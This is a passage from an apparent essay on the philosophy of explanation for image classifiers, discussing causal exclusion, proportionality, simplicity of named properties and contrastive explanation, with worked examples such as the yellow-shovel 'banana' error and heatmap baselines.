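These explanations are precise enough to check by masking the remaining pixels and running the model again. But a minimal set gives only positions and exact values, not which other values would have produced the same result. In the tomato example, the explanation is that the upper left pixel has a red value of 0.5, although any higher value would also have given a score of 1. Similarly, a few red pixels could be a minimal set both for a model that accepts only red shapes and for one that accepts red or round shapes,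 even though only the second would accept a blue disc.

### Can redness change while the pixels stay the same?

Baumgartner builds an exclusion argument from Woodward's own account of causation, with weaker premises than Kim's. It assumes only that Woodward's definition of a cause is correct, that redness depends on the pixel values without being identical to them, and that the pixel values make some difference to the output. Unlike Kim's argument, it doesn't assume that the pixel values are sufficient for the output or that overdetermination is rare.

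If redness, the pixel values and the output are all on one list of variables, redness can be a cause only if it can be changed while the pixel values stay the same. But nobody can turn a red disc blue without changing its pixels, and the new pixel values affect the output by a route that doesn't go through redness. The edit therefore fails Woodward's third and fourth conditions for an intervention on redness, so with these variables, redness is not a cause.

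Redness and roundness pass this test because an experimenter can make a blue disc or a red square, just as one can silence neuron C and leave B active. But an experimenter cannot change an image's redness without changing its pixel values, so redness and the pixel values fail the test.

Baumgartner shows why Woodward should not simply waive the requirement when an intervention is impossible. If impossible interventions satisfied the definition automatically, the first human step on the Moon would be a cause of Neil Armstrong's step off the lunar module, because these are the same event and nobody could intervene on one with respect to the other. In 2008 Woodward suggested instead that a causal claim has no clear meaning if the intervention it requires is impossible. Baumgartner replies that this doesn't help people who want to say that such properties are causes, because it only makes their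 claim meaningless instead of false. He adds that if no intervention can isolate the property's contribution, no experiment can show that the property contributes anything.

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that exclusion arguments rest on a mistake about what an experimenter should hold fixed. Weslake makes this reply precise. He allows two variables into the same causal model (here, a set of variables with equations linking them) only if someone could set each independently. A causal model can contain colour, shape and output, or pixel values and output, but not both colour and the pixel values that determine it. He then rewrites Woodward's third and fourth conditions to cover only variables that can appear together. Recolouring the disc now counts as an intervention on its colour even though the pixels must also change, provided the experimenter keeps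 the shape the same.

One of Weslake's reasons for this revision is that scientists don't control for variables that necessitate the one they are studying. For example, nobody tests whether heat melts ice by holding the motion of every molecule fixed. Another reason is that, for any variable, someone can invent a second variable that is tied to it by definition, as a temperature in Fahrenheit is tied to the same temperature in Celsius. If experimenters had to hold all of these fixed, nothing would count as a cause.

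The same point can be put in terms of probability. To find out whether redness adds anything to the pixel values, one would have to compare

P(output | red, these pixels) and P(output | not red, these pixels)

If these pixels make the disc red, the second probability is undefined, because it is conditional on something impossible. Weslake takes this argument from Elliott Sober. Weslake doesn't claim to settle the matter, but Baumgartner has since accepted that revised definitions of this kind block his own original argument. Gebharter and Sekatskaya's *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience* (2024) offers both a stronger version of the exclusion argument and a new way to overcome it.

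For image models, Weslake's reply seems right. An intervention is meant to show whether a model relies on redness or on some other property, such as roundness. If the pixel values had to stay fixed, redness would fail the test both in a model that relies entirely on colour and in one that ignores it, so the test could not show which property a model relies on.

The reply does not cover properties that depend on something outside the picture. The soprano's words mean what they do because of how people use them, so the same sound could have meant something else. Similarly, whether a product photograph is genuine depends on how somebody made it, and a camera and an image generator could in principle produce identical files. If an experimenter held the pixels fixed and changed only whether the picture was genuine, an AI-image detector's output could not change. The detector can respond to traces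 that cameras or generators leave in the pixels, but not to genuineness apart from those traces.

Many philosophers think mental properties also depend partly on a person's surroundings, so Weslake takes this kind of case seriously. He points out that in Woodward's theory a property is a cause if at least one suitable causal model represents it as one, so a property can still be a cause even if a particular model doesn't represent it that way. But he thinks needing this reply reveals a weakness in the theory.

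### Why an explanation needs a second case

Woodward also defines explanation, and Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, applies his definition to AI. On this view, explaining why a model gave an output takes more than naming its cause. It requires a generalisation, G, that relates changes in the input to changes in the output. If b is the model and X₁ the actual input, then G must give roughly the right output for X₁, and also for at least one other input, X₂, that has a different output:

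G(X₁) ≈ b(X₁), G(X₂) ≈ b(X₂), and b(X₁) ≠ b(X₂)

Buijsman's everyday example is a baseball that breaks a window. He thinks "It would not have broken if the ball had been slower" sounds like an explanation only because listeners supply the missing rule, that glass breaks when something hits it fast enough. "It would not have broken if the Earth had been heavier" could also be true, since the ball would have dropped before it reached the window, but it explains very little without a rule about gravity.

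The same thing can happen with a classifier. Buijsman describes a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel that a model labelled "banana". When the shovel was red or blue, the model's label was correct. The comparison shows that the colour mattered in this picture, but not whether the model would call any picture with enough yellow in it a banana, or only pictures with a yellow object of a certain shape.

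By this definition a heatmap does not explain a decision, because it marks the relevant pixels without giving another input, another output or a rule that connects them. Buijsman still sees some use for heatmaps. In one case, heatmaps for the tench, a kind of fish, kept highlighting human fingers. Someone who noticed this could realise that anglers like to be photographed holding their tench, and so work out the rule. But they would have to do this themselves, and may get the rule wrong.

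Minimal sets of pixels that are only sufficient for an output have a similar gap. They identify many pictures that would get the same output, but none that would get a different one. Halpern's necessity requirement brings his definition closer to Buijsman's. Rules can also leave cases uncovered. LORE, a rule-based method, might report that a bank's model refuses a clerk under 26 with no car and an income of 800, and separately that it would approve an income above 900. As Buijsman points out, neither statement covers an income of 850.

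The definition also handles the red-or-round model better than the simple test did. No rule about colour alone can explain the output for a red disc, because recolouring the disc never changes the output. A rule about both colour and shape can, because it correctly predicts an output of 0 for a blue square. The explanation therefore has to mention both properties, whereas redness alone explains the output of a model that accepts only red shapes.

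The definition allows G to be a rule about pixels, or even a table of every possible picture and its output. Buijsman thinks such a table would be a poor explanation because its variables are not abstract enough. This objection is close to Stephen Yablo's requirement that causes be proportional to their effects.

### Are these explanations causal at all?

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, has since argued that explanations of AI models are not causal in the strict sense. Researchers define a model as a mathematical function that they fit to data, and when they ask why it gave an output, they want to understand that function. A model is also software, which many philosophers regard as an abstract specification rather than a particular machine running it. If a faulty memory chip produces a wrong answer, the fault is in the computer, not the function. Causes belong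 to the physical world, so on this view the pixels of an image do not cause a model's output, just as 2 and 2 do not cause 4.

Erasmus and colleagues (2021), whom Buijsman quotes, take the opposite view. They describe feeding a mammogram into a network as a causal process, and the signals between its layers as causal interactions. Buijsman agrees that running a model involves causal processes on the chip, but denies that people want those processes explained. That may depend on who is asking. An engineer who wants to know how a model treats red shapes is asking about the function. A loan applicant may want to know why a bank turned them down on a particular day, and the answer includes a computer running the model.

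Dropping the word "cause" would change very little in how people test models. Buijsman keeps the idea that the output depends on the input, and argues that Woodward's conditions can still be met without the word. For example, a change to the input can affect the output only through the function. But this guarantee applies to inputs, and redness is not an input. Someone who recolours a disc must choose new values for hundreds of pixels, and may also alter its edges or brightness. There are many ways to make a disc blue, and the model's output may differ between them.

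The exclusion argument would lose much of its force. Causes may compete to produce an effect, but two descriptions of the same function do not. Suppose r(x) is 1 if the shape in picture x is red and 0 if it is not. A model f relies only on redness if, for every picture in the relevant range,

f(x) = h(r(x))

for some function h. In other words, all pictures with red shapes get the same output, and so do all pictures without them. This can be true even though the pixel values fix the output, because they also fix r(x). For the red-or-round model, h would need to take account of shape as well. A trained network would probably fit any such formula only approximately, and only for some pictures.

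Without causation, though, it is harder to say why the input explains the output and not the other way round. In his earlier paper, Buijsman gives the example of a flagpole and its shadow. One can calculate the length of either from the other, given the angle of the sun, but only the flagpole explains the shadow. On a causal account, this can be because the flagpole affects the shadow but not the reverse. Equations have no such direction. Some methods even start from a desired output, such as an approved loan, and calculate the smallest change to the input that would produce it.

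Buijsman's solution relies on the order in which a program runs. A computer has to process the input before it can return an output, and changing the output by hand would not alter the input. He grants that this direction from input to output may come from causation in the machines that run the program, so the explanation may still rely on physical causes.

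## How specific should the named property be?

Suppose an experiment shows that a model labels pictures "tomato" because of their colour. The model may respond to anything red, only to scarlet, or to any warm colour, and each would lead to different mistakes. Philosophers call a general property such as red a determinable, and its more specific forms, such as scarlet and crimson, its determinates. The terms are relative. Red is a determinable of scarlet, but *Can determinable properties earn their keep?* points out that it is also a determinate of coloured.

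An experimenter can make a round red disc square without changing its colour, but can't stop a scarlet disc being red while it stays scarlet. Choosing between red and scarlet is therefore a choice about how specifically to describe the disc's colour, while red and round are separate properties. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, illustrates the difference with a car crash. The wet road and the driver's anger were separate causes because either could have been different without the other. But "travelling at 50 miles per hour" and "travelling at over 30" describe the same cause in more and less detail, so the question is which description explains the crash better.

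### Sophie the pigeon

Stephen Yablo introduced the standard example in *Mental Causation* (1992). Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else, sees a scarlet target and pecks. "She pecked because it was scarlet" suggests that she would have ignored a crimson target, and "because it was coloured" suggests that she would have pecked at a blue one. "Because it was red" suggests neither. Yablo called a cause proportional to its effect when it contains enough detail for the effect and no more. He was responding to the exclusion argument. *Determining the mental to physical relationship* describes his view that a determinable and its determinate do not compete to be the cause.

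Yablo made the idea precise with a relation called screening off. A property C screens off another property C* from an effect E if E would still have happened had C been present without C*. In symbols, with > for "if the first had been true, the second would have been":

(C and not C*) > E

Rubenstein's survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* gives two conditions for a proportional cause:

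1. It screens off all of its determinates.
2. None of its determinables screens it off.

Redness meets both conditions. Sophie would still have pecked if the target had been red but not scarlet, and the same goes for every other shade of red, so redness screens off each shade. She would not have pecked if the target had been coloured but not red, so being coloured does not screen off redness. Scarlet therefore fails the second condition, and being coloured fails the first.

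The answer would change for a different pigeon. McDonnell (2017), in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, imagines Alice, who pecks only at scarlet things. For Alice, scarlet is the proportional cause and redness is too general. Both birds peck at the same scarlet target, so we can tell how specific each explanation should be only from how the birds respond to other colours.

Woodward's version compares whole variables. Changes in the cause variable should match changes in the effect, so that the variable gives accurate information about when the effect would be different and nothing more. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" does this for Sophie, since every change in it starts or stops the pecking. A variable that lists every shade is also accurate, but some of its changes, such as from taupe to cyan, make no difference to her. The two-valued variable is therefore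 more proportional by Woodward's original standard.

### Must causes be proportional?

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober (2012) objected in *Against Proportionality* that a claim about a cause can be true without being proportional. Suppose Y depends on X, and Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is in fact 3, then its being 3 caused Y to be 6, even though 22 would have had the same effect. Similarly, in the tomato classifier, a red value above 0.5 at the left pixel would also have given a score of 1, but it would be odd to conclude that 0.5 did not cause the score.

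Woodward agrees with them. His blog post *Proportionality* (2021) distinguishes two faults in causal claims. A claim may assert a dependence that does not exist, such as that Sophie pecks at any coloured target, or it may omit one that does, as naming "scarlet" as the cause omits her response to crimson. The first fault makes the claim false, while the second only makes it less informative, and does so by degrees. On this view, proportionality is a reason to prefer one true claim to another.

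McDonnell argues that a stricter view would make most everyday causal claims false. Drinking hemlock would not have caused Socrates's death, because another poison would also have killed him. A dog's bark would not have woken the baby, because a slammed door would have done so too. Backup causes create the same problem. If Suzy breaks a window with a rock, and Billy would have thrown one had she not, then on the strict view the proportional cause is "a child's throw", and Suzy's throw is not a cause. Some philosophers need the strict view for their answer to the exclusion argument, because they want redness to be a cause and scarlet not to be. McDonnell thinks this does not justify making so many everyday claims false, and keeps proportionality only as a virtue of explanations.

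McDonald defends the strict view in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, arguing that every causal claim assumes a range of alternatives. On this view, the cause variable should cover that whole range (exhaustivity), and no two of its values should be able to hold at once (exclusivity). In the usual story, the alternative to drinking hemlock is not drinking it, in which case Socrates would have lived, so drinking hemlock is proportional after all. If his jailer was instead bound to give him either hemlock milk or hemlock leaves, the proportional cause is consuming hemlock, which is also what people would naturally say.

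McDonnell doubts that causal judgements depend on such details, because people who aren't told them still agree about these examples. McDonald replies that listeners fill in the details, as they do in any conversation, by assuming that the speaker has mentioned everything relevant.

Anyone explaining a model can avoid much of this dispute, because both sides accept that a proportional cause makes a better explanation. If a classifier accepts any red shape, it may be true that it accepted a scarlet disc "because it was scarlet", but that explanation would lead people to predict, wrongly, that it would reject a crimson one. McDonald's point about alternatives is useful here whether or not it successfully defends the strict view. The person giving the explanation can say which pictures it is meant to cover instead of leaving that to the listener.

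### The variables problem

Franklin-Hall's objection applies even if proportionality is only a virtue of explanations. Woodward lets almost anything with at least two values count as a variable, including one whose only values are "scarlet" and "cyan". Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so every change in this variable changes whether she pecks. It matches her pecking as well as a variable with the values "red" and "not red" does, so the rule gives no reason to prefer redness.

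McDonald would reject this variable because scarlet and cyan aren't exhaustive. A paint chip could also be beige or olive green. The variable would be acceptable only near a paint factory that made nothing but scarlet and cyan chips, where "because it was scarlet" would be a good explanation.

Franklin-Hall considers a broader requirement, that the variable should cover every way the effect could come about. This favours redness over the pair of scarlet and cyan. But Sophie would presumably also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum with electricity. The most complete cause is then "red, or food, or a tickle on the chin, or electrical stimulation", which explains very little about why she pecked this time. Similarly, an ecologist explaining a shortage of rabbits could no longer just mention the foxes, but would have to give the cause as "foxes, or a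 flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake".

Franklin-Hall shows that such lists can still qualify if we also require stability, meaning that the link between cause and effect should hold in many different circumstances. Sophie's response to red needs light, and her response to food may need moving air to carry the smell. The long list needs all of these conditions together, so it is less stable than redness alone. But someone can build the conditions into the list, as in "red and well lit, or food and moving air". The new list is even more unwieldy, yet it meets every requirement. Franklin-Hall calls the general difficulty the variables problem, because the rules provide a way to compare variables but no way to choose which ones to compare.

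Woodward's answer draws on how scientists choose variables. Among other things, they use separate variables for things that they can change independently and that work through different pathways. An experimenter can feed Sophie without showing her anything red, and food affects her brain through a different pathway than colour does, so colour and food should be two variables. Rubenstein objects that this approach still needs precise rules for what counts as one intervention or one pathway.

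Thomas Blanchard (2020) proposed a more formal test, which Buijsman adapts for AI. It uses two comparisons between possible causes:

- A is more abstract than B if the actual value of B implies the actual value of A, but not the other way round.
- A is more specific than B if B is a function of A and some other variables, and changing those others while A keeps its actual value alters neither A nor the predicted effect.

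Buijsman prefers the cause that is more specific in Blanchard's sense and, if neither is more specific, the more abstract one. Let "stimulating" mean red, or food, or a tickle. While the target stays red, adding or removing food changes neither its colour nor the pecking, so redness is more specific than "stimulating" and Buijsman prefers it. Scarlet is not more specific than redness in this sense, because a target cannot become crimson, bordeaux or another shade of red while it stays scarlet. Neither is more specific, so Buijsman prefers redness, which is more abstract.

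However, *Defining and Evaluating the Degrees of Abstraction in Explanations with Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lemeire and Buijsman, 2025) presents a case that Blanchard's test gets wrong. Suppose a pigeon pecks at red and yellow targets, and call anything that is red or yellow "redow". A target cannot turn yellow while it stays red, so redness is not more specific than redow. Redow is more abstract, so by the test, the better explanation is "it pecked because the target was redow".

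Another response is to allow only natural properties, the ones that mark real divisions in the world. Rubenstein describes a problem with this too. Suppose physicists discovered that all red or yellow objects, and no others, reflected a special kind of photon. Redow would then be a natural property, but if the pigeon's eyes couldn't detect the difference, the discovery wouldn't help explain why it pecked. The same would apply to a classifier that received only pixel values.

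For models, part of the difficulty goes away once we specify whether we are explaining a model's general behavior or a single decision. A developer who wants to know everything that makes a classifier answer "tomato" needs the full list of properties that do so, which may well be untidy for a trained network. Someone asking about one picture needs only the properties on that list that were present in the picture. Likewise, an explanation of why Sophie pecked at the scarlet target can leave out food and chin-tickling, because both were absent.

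Proportionality also can't rule out a property that merely accompanies the cause. A coin makes a certain sound when it hits the floor because of its size and shape. But coins of different values usually differ in size and shape, so if the coin's value had been different, the sound probably would have been too. Comparing levels of detail doesn't help, because a coin's value is neither a more general nor a more specific description of its shape. Someone has to separate value from size and shape, for example by dropping a blank disc of the same metal, size and shape.

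### Measuring proportionality

Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, turned these ideas into numbers. They used entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

The outcome of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2. The information that a cause X gives about an effect Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

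I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The researchers calculate this as if an experimenter had set X, so that a common cause of X and Y cannot inflate the figure. They then define two measures, each running from 0 to 1:

proportionality = I(Y; X) / H(Y, X)

specificity of the cause = I(Y; X) / H(Y)

H(Y, X) is the uncertainty about the cause and effect together. It grows when the cause variable makes distinctions that don't matter to the effect, so such distinctions lower the proportionality. They don't lower the specificity, which is the share of the uncertainty about the effect that the cause removes. Specificity here measures control over the effect, and is unrelated to the sense in which scarlet is more specific than red.

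Their simplest example fits Sophie if she sees scarlet, crimson, cyan and navy targets equally often. She pecks at the first two, so the uncertainty about her pecking is 1 bit. Knowing whether the target is red removes all of it, and so does knowing the exact shade. But the exact shade has an entropy of 2 bits, so its proportionality is only ½. Knowing only whether the target is scarlet leaves 0.69 bits of uncertainty on average, because a target that isn't scarlet still has a one in three chance of being crimson.

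| Cause variable | Proportionality | Specificity of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Red or not | 1 | 1 |
| Exact shade | 0.5 | 1 |
| Scarlet or not | 0.21 | 0.31 |

Gebharter and Eronen prove that an abstract variable can at best equal the specificity of the detailed variable that determines it, as redness does here. They also show that the two measures can rank causes differently. In one example, the abstract cause is slightly more proportional than the detailed one (0.085 against 0.069) but less specific (0.158 against 0.195).

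Woodward judges explanations by how many questions they answer about what would have happened if things had been different. Gebharter and Eronen argue that specificity measures this and that proportionality is irrelevant. Woodward's later definition supports them, because it drops the requirement that the cause variable make no superfluous distinctions and keeps only the requirement that it be informative.

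As the table shows, "red" is a better explanation than "scarlet or not" because it answers more questions about what Sophie would do. A complete list of shades answers at least as many, but people prefer "red" because it is shorter and easier to use. Gebharter and Eronen deliberately set aside such practical advantages. By their measure, the full set of pixel values always explains an image model's output at least as well as any property a person could name. For people trying to understand the model, the practical advantages are the main reason to name a property at all.

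The right level of detail also depends on whether someone is explaining the decision or the score. Suppose a classifier labels scarlet and crimson shapes "tomato" and cyan and navy ones "other", but gives each shade a slightly different score. For the label, the figures are the same as for Sophie's pecking. For the exact score, the shade gets 1 on both measures and redness gets ½ on both. "Because it was red" therefore explains the label fully but leaves out half of what determines the score.

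These figures depend on how common each shade is. If half the targets were scarlet and half cyan, "scarlet or not" would score 1 on both measures, which is what McDonald would expect near the paint factory.

### The banana and the yellow shovel

The dragonfly on the yellow shovel, which a classifier labelled "banana", is a real case of this problem. The classifier's correct answers for the red and blue shovels rule out "because the shovel was coloured", but they leave at least three explanations of the mistake, which Buijsman arranges from least to most abstract:

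- These particular pixels were yellow.
- The shovel was yellow.
- The image was mostly yellow.

The shovel fills most of the picture, so turning it red changed all three properties at once. Buijsman prefers the third explanation because the classifier is unlikely to need exactly those pixels to be yellow and would plausibly make the same mistake with other mostly yellow pictures. This guess is reasonable, but the photographs of red and blue shovels can't confirm it.

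Three more pictures could. The first is a mirror image of the original, which puts the yellow on a different set of pixels. In the second, the same yellow shovel lies far from the camera on grey gravel, so that it takes up little of the frame. The third replaces the shovel with a yellow cloth that covers at least the same pixels. The dragonfly stays in all of them. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of answers:

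| What causes the label "banana" | Original | Red shovel | Mirror image | Distant yellow shovel | Yellow cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These pixels being yellow | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| The shovel being yellow | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The image being mostly yellow | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The mirror image and the distant shovel would be enough to distinguish the three explanations. The cloth is a further check, which may show that none of them is right. If the classifier output "banana" for the mirror image but not for the distant shovel or the cloth, it would seem to need a large yellow object of roughly that shape. If it output "banana" for all three inputs, any noticeable amount of yellow might be enough.

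More pictures could then settle the details. Moving the camera back in small steps would show how much yellow counts as "mostly". Recolouring the shovel lemon, mustard and orange would show whether the classifier responds to yellow in general or to a narrower range of shades. This is the same question as the one about Sophie and Alice.

### Choosing the simplest description

Lemeire and Buijsman propose using description length to decide how specific the named property should be. The Kolmogorov complexity of something, written K, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of 1,000 random digits needs a program about as long as the string, because the program has to contain the digits. A string that repeats "0001" 250 times needs only a short program containing "0001" and an instruction to repeat it. For a set of pictures, K is the length of the shortest program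 that determines whether any given picture belongs to the set.

A set S is decomposable if it can be split into two different parts, S₁ and S₂, without making the description longer:

K(S) = K(S₁) + K(S₂ | S₁)

The last term is the extra length needed to describe S₂ for someone who already has the shortest program for S₁. The equation only has to hold up to a constant, which depends on the programming language. "Red or yellow" is decomposable, because a program for it has to test for red and then for yellow anyway. The set of all squares is not decomposable, because dividing it into small and large squares would require a size limit that the original description didn't need.

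The best explanation of a decision is then a set of inputs that contains the input in question, gets the same answer from the model for every member, and is as large as possible without being decomposable. For Sophie and the scarlet target, this is the set of red targets. The set of scarlet targets is smaller than it needs to be, and "red, or food, or a tickle" is decomposable. The definition also distinguishes redow from "brightly coloured". Both cover several colours, but a program can test for brightness with a single number.

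Now suppose the tests with the shovel pointed to "mostly yellow". A short program can identify that set by counting the yellow pixels and checking whether they make up more than half. Splitting the set into lighter and darker pictures would need an extra rule, so the set is not decomposable. The set of pictures in which these particular pixels are yellow is too small, because those pixels fill most of the frame and the set therefore lies inside "mostly yellow". "Mostly yellow, or showing a banana" would also cover ordinary bananas, but it is decomposable, because recognising a banana takes a separate and much longer program. The set of pictures with a yellow shovel is ruled out because it includes the distant shovel, which the classifier did not label "banana". The proposal therefore gives the same answer as Buijsman's guess.

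It gives that answer only because the tests had already shown how the classifier responds to the other pictures. If the classifier had instead labelled every yellow shovel "banana" and ignored the cloth, the definition would identify the set of pictures with yellow shovels. Lemeire and Buijsman combine properties by taking the pictures that have all of them, but combining "contains a shovel" with "contains something yellow" would not produce that set, because a picture with both properties might show a red shovel next to a yellow bucket.

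Exceptions are a bigger problem, because the definition requires the model to give the same answer for every picture in the set, and a real classifier would probably label some mostly yellow pictures "lemon" or "school bus". A single exception disqualifies "mostly yellow", and a set that left out every exception could take a very long program to describe. Buijsman's earlier definition of explanation allows a margin of error, and this one would need something similar to work on trained networks.

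Whether a property counts as simple also depends on which properties the programming language can already test for. Lemeire and Buijsman point out that "something stimulating" could become a good explanation of a pigeon's pecking if researchers could measure one brain signal that food, tickling and bright colours all produced. Similarly, a language with the classifier built in could describe everything the classifier calls a banana in a single command. Translating that command into an ordinary language would add a constant length, but the constant could be as long as the network itself, which may have millions of parameters.

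Lemeire and Buijsman acknowledge that no algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and they recommend using their definitions to compare explanations that people have already proposed. For the shovel, someone has to think of "mostly yellow" and collect the pictures to test it, unless an algorithm can learn from the model's responses which images belong together.

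## How does the answer depend on what the decision is compared with?

Someone who asks why a classifier labelled the dragonfly on the yellow shovel "banana" may want to know why it didn't answer "dragonfly", or why it didn't answer "lemon". The shovel's colour could explain why it didn't answer "dragonfly", but not why it didn't answer "lemon", because lemons are yellow too. Philosophers call an explanation contrastive if it answers a question of the form "Why this rather than that?", and they call the "that" the foil.

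People often leave the foil unstated, so they may get an answer to a different question. White, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination*, recall the priest who asked Willie Sutton why he robbed banks. Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why he robbed at all, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than anything else.

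### Stress, contrast classes and differences

Fred Dretske pointed out in 1972 that stressing a different word can make a true explanation false. In his example, Clyde will inherit a fortune only if he marries, so he marries Bertha. It is true that he *married* Bertha to get the money, but false that he married *Bertha* to get it, because marrying anyone else would also have got him the money. Both explanations are about the same wedding, but the stress determines whether it is compared with staying single or with marrying someone else.

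Bas van Fraassen built such comparisons into a theory of explanation in 1980. On his account, a why-question has a topic, a contrast class of alternatives to it, and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of fact would count as an answer. For "Why did Adam eat the apple?", the alternatives could be other people who might have eaten it, other fruits he might have eaten, or other things he might have done with the apple. For a classifier, the widest contrast class is the full list of categories, but a user usually has only one or two of them in mind. The relevance relation can also differ between users, since one may want to know about the photograph and another about the training data.

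In an example from the philosopher Khalifa, how hard Jane and John each worked might help explain why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry, but it would not help explain why Jane did well in chemistry rather than biology.

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton compares explanation with a controlled experiment. A drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than last year, if there was no drought last year. It doesn't explain why India had a famine when an equally dry country didn't. A lack of food reserves might explain that, if the other country had plenty. Under Lipton's difference condition, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q didn't happen.

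David Lewis proposed a looser rule, that the cause of P need only be something that would not have caused Q. For example, he explained why he went to Monash University rather than Oxford by citing an invitation from Monash. Lipton objects that if Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would not explain his choice, yet it would still pass Lewis's test because it would not have caused him to go to Oxford.

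### Two explanations for one bird

Suppose a classifier receives a photograph of a male northern cardinal, which is red and has a pointed crest. Its categories include the blue jay, which also has a crest, and the summer tanager, which is also red but has no crest. Let r be 1 if the bird is red and 0 if it is blue, and let k be 1 if it has a crest and 0 if not. The classifier computes:

cardinal = r + k

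blue jay = (1 − r) + k

tanager = r + (1 − k)

| Picture | Cardinal | Blue jay | Tanager | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, crest (original) | 2 | 1 | 1 | Cardinal |
| Blue, crest | 1 | 2 | 0 | Blue jay |
| Red, no crest | 1 | 0 | 2 | Tanager |

The cardinal's lead over the blue jay is 2r − 1, which depends only on colour, so colour explains why the label was "cardinal" rather than "blue jay". Its lead over the tanager is 2k − 1, which depends only on the crest, so the crest explains why the label was "cardinal" rather than "tanager". The cardinal's score alone doesn't show this difference, because it falls from 2 to 1 whether the bird loses its colour or its crest. A heatmap wouldn't show it either, since the crest is red and both explanations involve the same pixels.

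Causes need a comparison as much as effects do. Smoking one packet of cigarettes a day raises the risk of cancer compared with smoking none, and lowers it compared with smoking three. Christopher Hitchcock, in *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims*, observes that some philosophers had followed Dretske in studying contrasts in causal claims and others had followed van Fraassen in studying them in explanations, with almost no contact between the two groups. He gives a single account of both, in which causes change the probabilities of their effects. Jonathan Schaffer later argued that causation itself always has four parts: one thing rather than another causes one outcome rather than another.

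The full explanation for the photograph is that it was labeled "cardinal" rather than "blue jay" because the bird is red rather than blue. Naming the alternatives also avoids a problem with saying that Sophie the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet, which could suggest that she would ignore a crimson one. She pecked, rather than not pecking, because the target was scarlet rather than cyan, not because it was scarlet rather than crimson.

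### Does the contrast add anything?

David-Hillel Ruben doubted in 1987 that contrasts need a special kind of explanation. On this view, "P rather than Q" just means "P and not Q", and ordinary explanations can deal with each half. The view looks especially plausible for a classifier, which returns only one label. An explanation of why it returned "cardinal" seems to imply that it couldn't have returned "blue jay".

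Lipton replies that if this were enough, an explanation that worked for one foil would work for all of them. Suppose Johnson beats Christie in a race because it is held at high altitude, where Johnson runs well and Christie doesn't. Johnson's win also rules out a win for Williams, but the altitude doesn't explain why Johnson beats Williams, who runs well there too. There are also contrasts in which neither outcome rules out the other. Smith rather than Jones may have developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, because only Smith had untreated syphilis, even though Smith's illness didn't prevent Jones from developing it too.

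Ruben could explain "not blue jay" separately, by citing the red plumage, instead of deducing it from "cardinal". But an explanation of "cardinal and not blue jay" would still have to mention the crest, which is necessary for the label "cardinal" but doesn't distinguish the two birds. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes another position, that the two sides disagree only about language. That may be right about what explanations ultimately are. Someone with a complete account of all three scores could work out the answer for any foil without a special theory of contrast. But most users don't have such an account and want one answer, and without a foil nobody can tell whether to give them the colour or the crest.

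Tim Miller, a computer scientist, turned Lipton's condition into a formal definition for AI. He defines a contrastive cause as a pair of settings for the same variables in a causal model. The actual setting must be part of a cause of the actual output, the alternative setting must be part of what would cause the foil, and the two must share no values. For example, if the actual cause of "cardinal" is (red, crest) and a cause of "blue jay" would be (blue, crest), removing the shared crest leaves (red, blue) as the contrastive cause. Miller gives a parallel definition for comparing two real inputs, as when someone asks why one photograph was labeled "cardinal" and another "blue jay".

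Some foils require changing several properties at once. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) uses an example from Miller about a creature with six legs and four wings, presumably a bee. With two wings it would probably be a fly, so the number of wings explains why it is classified as a bee rather than a fly. To be classified as a spider, it would need both eight legs and no wings, so explaining "bee" rather than "spider" requires both the number of legs and the number of wings.

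Classifiers are unusually well suited to contrastive explanation. Lipton says that we would ideally compare a thing with itself, such as Smith with paresis and the same Smith without it. Since that is impossible, we compare Smith with another person, Jones. An experimenter can come much closer to the ideal with a classifier by giving it the same photograph with only the bird's colour changed.

### The contrast hidden in a heatmap

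Most heatmaps involve a comparison that the user did not choose. SHAP's baseline is the model's average output over a set of examples, so its scores explain why the output differs from that average. Integrated Gradients often uses a black image as its baseline, so its scores explain why the output differs from the output for a black image, which few people looking at a photograph of a bird want to know.

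The choice matters most for black objects. Suppose a classifier detects crows by checking whether a bird is darker than the sky behind it. For a picture of two pixels, where b is the brightness of the bird and s the brightness of the sky, its score is

F = max(0, s − b)

A black crow against a white sky has b = 0 and s = 1, so F = 1. A uniform image of any shade scores 0, and any such image could serve as the baseline. Integrated Gradients then gives these scores:

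| Baseline image | Crow | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White | 1 | 0 |

With a black baseline the crow gets no credit, like any pure black pixel, but with a white baseline it gets all of it. The model, the photograph and the property that produced the score (the bird is darker than the sky) are the same in every row. SHAP would also give the crow no credit if every baseline example showed a black bird against a white sky. The output would then equal the average, and both pixels would score 0.

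Methods that cover parts of the image have the same problem. White and colleagues point out that LIME and similar methods compare each patch with a grey, black or blurred one, rather than with what would be there if the picture belonged to another category. They add that a blurred patch may be so similar to the original that the method underestimates the patch's importance.

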